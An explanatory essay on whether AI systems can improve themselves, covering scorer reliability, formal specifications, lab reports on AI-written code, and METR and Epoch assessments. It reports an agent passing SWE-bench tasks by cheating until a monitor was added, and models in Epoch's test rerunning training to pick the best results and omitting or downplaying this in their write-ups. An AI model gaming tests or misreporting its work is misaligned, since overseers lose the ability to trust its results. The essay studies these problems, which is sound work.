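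The team's own results suggest that better scoring can help a great deal. The team added the judge of task quality and a monitor that watches how the agent works. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent passed by cheating then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The cheating rates can include only detected cheating. People designed the new defences after studying how the agent had misbehaved, so the scorer didn't improve by itself.

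Training can improve a critic too. Wu and Raghunathan found that when an untrained critic guided revisions, its ratings rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. On the hardest science questions, their 8-billion-parameter model's success rate was 1.5% without a critic, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one. A model about 30 times as large reached only 8.0% without a critic. But the trained critic had learned from reference solutions. The Red Queen Gödel Machine likewise depended on human judgments to choose its new reviewers.

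Lin and colleagues tested improvement without such outside answers, using the system described earlier in which an agent and its evaluator both get new instructions between rounds. A fixed reviewer decides whether to keep a new evaluator. To isolate the evaluator's contribution, they compared the full system with a version whose evaluator couldn't change:

| Tasks | Fixed evaluator | Improving evaluator | Benchmark's own scores as feedback |
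| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 35.4% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Banking service | 47.1% | 49.5% | 56.4% |

The improving evaluator did better on both sets, but only by about as much as the results varied between runs. So the evidence that scorers can improve is good when they have outside answers and weaker when they don't. None of these experiments shows a scorer keeping pace with an agent over a long series of improvements.

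### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof covers every possible input, so it eliminates the false positives that come from testing too few inputs. But it shows only that the program meets a formal specification, and somebody has to write that specification correctly.

Suppose an agent has to prove that its sorting function always returns a list in order from smallest to largest. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

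Some errors are harder to notice. One common definition of a median is a value with no more than half of the numbers below it and no more than half above it. By that definition, 3 is a median of `[1,2,3,4]`, so a valid proof could show that the faulty median function from the first section meets the definition.

In a footnote, the Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as specified. This is a smaller obstacle for an agent that writes each program with a proof that it meets its specification, because the checker then has to verify only that proof. The theorem doesn't address whether the specification is the right one.

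A specification's author can test it before use by trying it on known examples, checking that obviously wrong programs fail, and asking another expert to read it. This is practical for many theorems because the statement is far shorter than the proof. It still requires care, as the faulty Lean statements in the first section show. A statement also depends on definitions, which may be much longer than the statement itself.

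It is hard to write down everything that matters for most software. A specification for a booking system could require that no two customers get the same seat, but not that the staff find the system pleasant to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their ranking of scorers, which shows how reliably a scorer can check work but not which goals are worth checking. The Qwen team adds that people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. They may then have to revise the specification, which is another form of human feedback.

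## What AI laboratories report about work done with little human input

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, the whole company is a kind of self-improvement loop, far larger than the experiments described so far, though people still take part in it. The companies publish several figures related to how much of the work people do, but these figures measure very different things.

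### Who writes Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025. The figure is the number of merged lines that Anthropic's software can attribute to Claude, divided by all merged lines. It may be slightly low, because the software misses some of Claude's work and the total includes lines that other programs generated. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

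A line count doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Even if Claude wrote every line of a program, an engineer may have set the goal and asked for corrections along the way.

Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers direct and review the code, and that its researchers still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They do seem to correct Claude less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded, and it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

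### From more code to faster research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, researchers' effective output would have more than doubled under several standard economic models. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

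Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much on the projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, partly because of its sample size and coarse questions.

People may also work faster without producing proportionally more value. METR's 2026 survey of AI use separates speed from value because workers may spend time on tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years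 of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence than a survey, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. By February 2026, so many developers were refusing to work without AI that METR considered the results unreliable. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small.

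Even a large speedup in coding may have a modest effect on the whole company. Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how much faster it has become. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times as fast. If that part took no time at all, the job would still go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already noticed one such limit, since people now can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But it also argues that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If only 5% had to stay at human speed, the limit would be a factor of 20.

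### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

A better measure is how quickly Anthropic's models improve. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as showing that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

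The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal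 models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration, rather than 80% of all progress, to AI. If the rate of progress went from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. On this simple reading, about 40% of current progress depends on AI assistance, and most of the rest still comes from the people and computers that produced the old rate.

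Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had some independence, since it took no payment and could disclose the existence of the redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the main point.

Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. The assessment therefore describes a company where people work much faster with AI but are still needed to develop it.

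#### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra (2026) works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms, and researchers can speed up only the algorithmic improvements.

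Suppose computation and algorithms each contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 with the same growth in computation, algorithms have to contribute 3 units, three times as much as before. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds of the total, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

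Better algorithms also require experiments, which need computers. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experimental computation matter equally, so that

rate of new algorithms = √(work × computation)

With computation unchanged, doubling the rate requires about four times as much work, and tripling it requires about nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report for internal models. But staff reports are weak evidence, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If work mattered only half as much as computation, the required work would grow with the cube of the rate instead of the square, and the range would be 8 to 27 times.

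If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the company would also see a single doubling if AI gave it a one-time boost that later faded as ideas got harder to find. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see whether the rate keeps rising, which one year of data on a benchmark index can't show.

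### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on an internal set of AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems, speeding up code and improving another model. The summary score, called the Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Index, is meant to measure the ability to self-improve directly. Sol and Terra are the two larger of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
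| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The index rose by 16.2 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines the test scores. The index isn't a plain average, which would be 47.3% for Sol. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, scored slightly above GPT-5.5 on the index, although it did worse on three of the four tests and only 0.8 points better on debugging. The index must therefore give debugging a very large weight or include something that isn't in the table.

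Sol's score of 57.9% measures its performance on separate tasks that people chose, not how much of the work of improving itself it can do. The index also doesn't measure whether one improvement leads to another. The Decoder reports that Sol also carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, from a fairly underspecified prompt. That is a substantial piece of work to delegate, but it improved Luna, not Sol. Karpathy's autoresearch similarly improved a small model, not the agent running the experiments.

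OpenAI reports that its internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (fragments of text), grew about 22-fold in six months, but says that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three models it covers reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Research with a clear score

The strongest company results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a quick test. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original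 code was, so Anthropic doesn't present it as the gain to expect in real training. But the models and people started from the same code, so comparing them is still informative.

In another project, Anthropic had agents investigate whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

(method's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 50%. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation.

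People had chosen the problem and designed the score. The agents found a method that did very well on the test they could run, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so success on the test only partly predicted success at the goal.

### Research without one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

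On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. They reran nearly identical training and kept the best outcome, which Fable 5 wrote in its working notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a change has no effect on the average score, but chance makes individual runs vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up and Sol left them out, so a person had to check the experiments to find out what had worked.

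Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the method, but didn't match the original score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Even with the right idea, the models had trouble carrying it through experiments that at first seemed to fail.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Two cases are a small sample. Authors may also prefer their own approach to somebody else's, but they know the problem better than almost any other reviewer could.

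Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment on a smaller scale. It deliberately chose 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what to do next. A judge that had seen how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at suggesting how to recover from a researcher's mistake, but they can't yet replace a researcher with good judgment.

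Newer models still show this difference between benchmarks and open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's main measure at Anthropic was a version of the same index, so a doubled score may not mean a doubled ability to do research.

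### Why slow and disputed scores are harder to learn from

When a test takes minutes, an agent can try hundreds of ideas, as autoresearch did in two days. When each test is a long training run, the agent can try far fewer, and random variation makes each result less reliable. Suppose a new method improves the average score by half a point, while individual runs vary by about one point by chance. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 32 runs of each method. At 50 GPU-hours per run, one comparison would use 3,200 GPU-hours, more than either model's whole budget in Epoch's test. Stockfish's volunteers can detect much smaller gains because a chess game takes so little computing that they can run hundreds of thousands.

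Research is also hard to score when reviewers disagree about its quality. Suppose each reviewer picks the better of two research projects 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 65 reviewers to be right 95% of the time. But reviewers often share opinions about what good research looks like, so adding more of them would help less. The same is true of model judges that miss the same errors.

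When scores take a long time to arrive, people cope partly by choosing which experiments are worth running. Anthropic says its staff still make these choices. The judgment involved is difficult to train because evidence about a choice may arrive months later, and a researcher may never learn whether an abandoned idea would have worked.

### Two mathematical results

Once a mathematical proof is written in Lean, its correctness is not open to the same dispute. In 2026, AI helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, two of them with very different amounts of human help.

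The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices can take 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

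A method refutes this if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, as in 2^√n. With 10,000 variables, 2^√n and 2^(n/100) both equal 2¹⁰⁰. With a million variables, 2^√n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, while 2^(n/100) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. However small δ is, 2^√n eventually falls below 2^(δn). It still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so a method like this wouldn't settle whether P equals NP, the larger question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

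OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

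Here the model found the decisive idea by itself, which is much more than people delegated in the work covered by Anthropic's coding figures. People had posed the question and written the mathematics the model learned from, and they later improved on the first proof. A proof checker would not have prompted that improvement, because it accepts long and short proofs equally.

In November 2026, a mathematician who guided Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It says that, apart from certain known exceptions, the extended function equals zero only where s has a real part of ½. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced.

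Lean's check was automatic, but the mathematician's guidance was human feedback. Somebody also had to check that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis correctly. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so a version that did not exclude these "trivial" zeros would be false. Schaul's closed system for proving the same hypothesis therefore remains a thought experiment.

Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who had the ideas, so a checked proof doesn't show how much humans helped. Only a record of the work can show that. The record would also show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, which matters for estimating how often to expect such a success.

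### A solved problem and a better solver

Neither result shows an agent improving indefinitely. For a single theorem, the score goes from 0 to 1 when Lean accepts a proof, and further attempts can't raise it. Finding a proof also doesn't make the agent better at the next problem unless somebody trains it on the proof or lets it use the theorem.

A solved problem can still help with later ones. Mathematicians had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in many arguments that other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer show that the problems are hard, which raises many new questions, and the new algorithm may help answer some of them. An agent could work through these questions, using Lean to score its answers. People, or another system they trusted, would still have to decide which answers mattered.

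To show continuing improvement, researchers would have to give successive versions of an agent new problems of comparable difficulty, with the same budget, and find that each version solved more than the last. To show that the agent was driving the improvement, they would also have to let each version build the next and compare the results with versions built by people. Weco made a small comparison of this kind with AIDE², and its agent reached about the same final score as the human-designed product. No AI company has published such a test for its main models.
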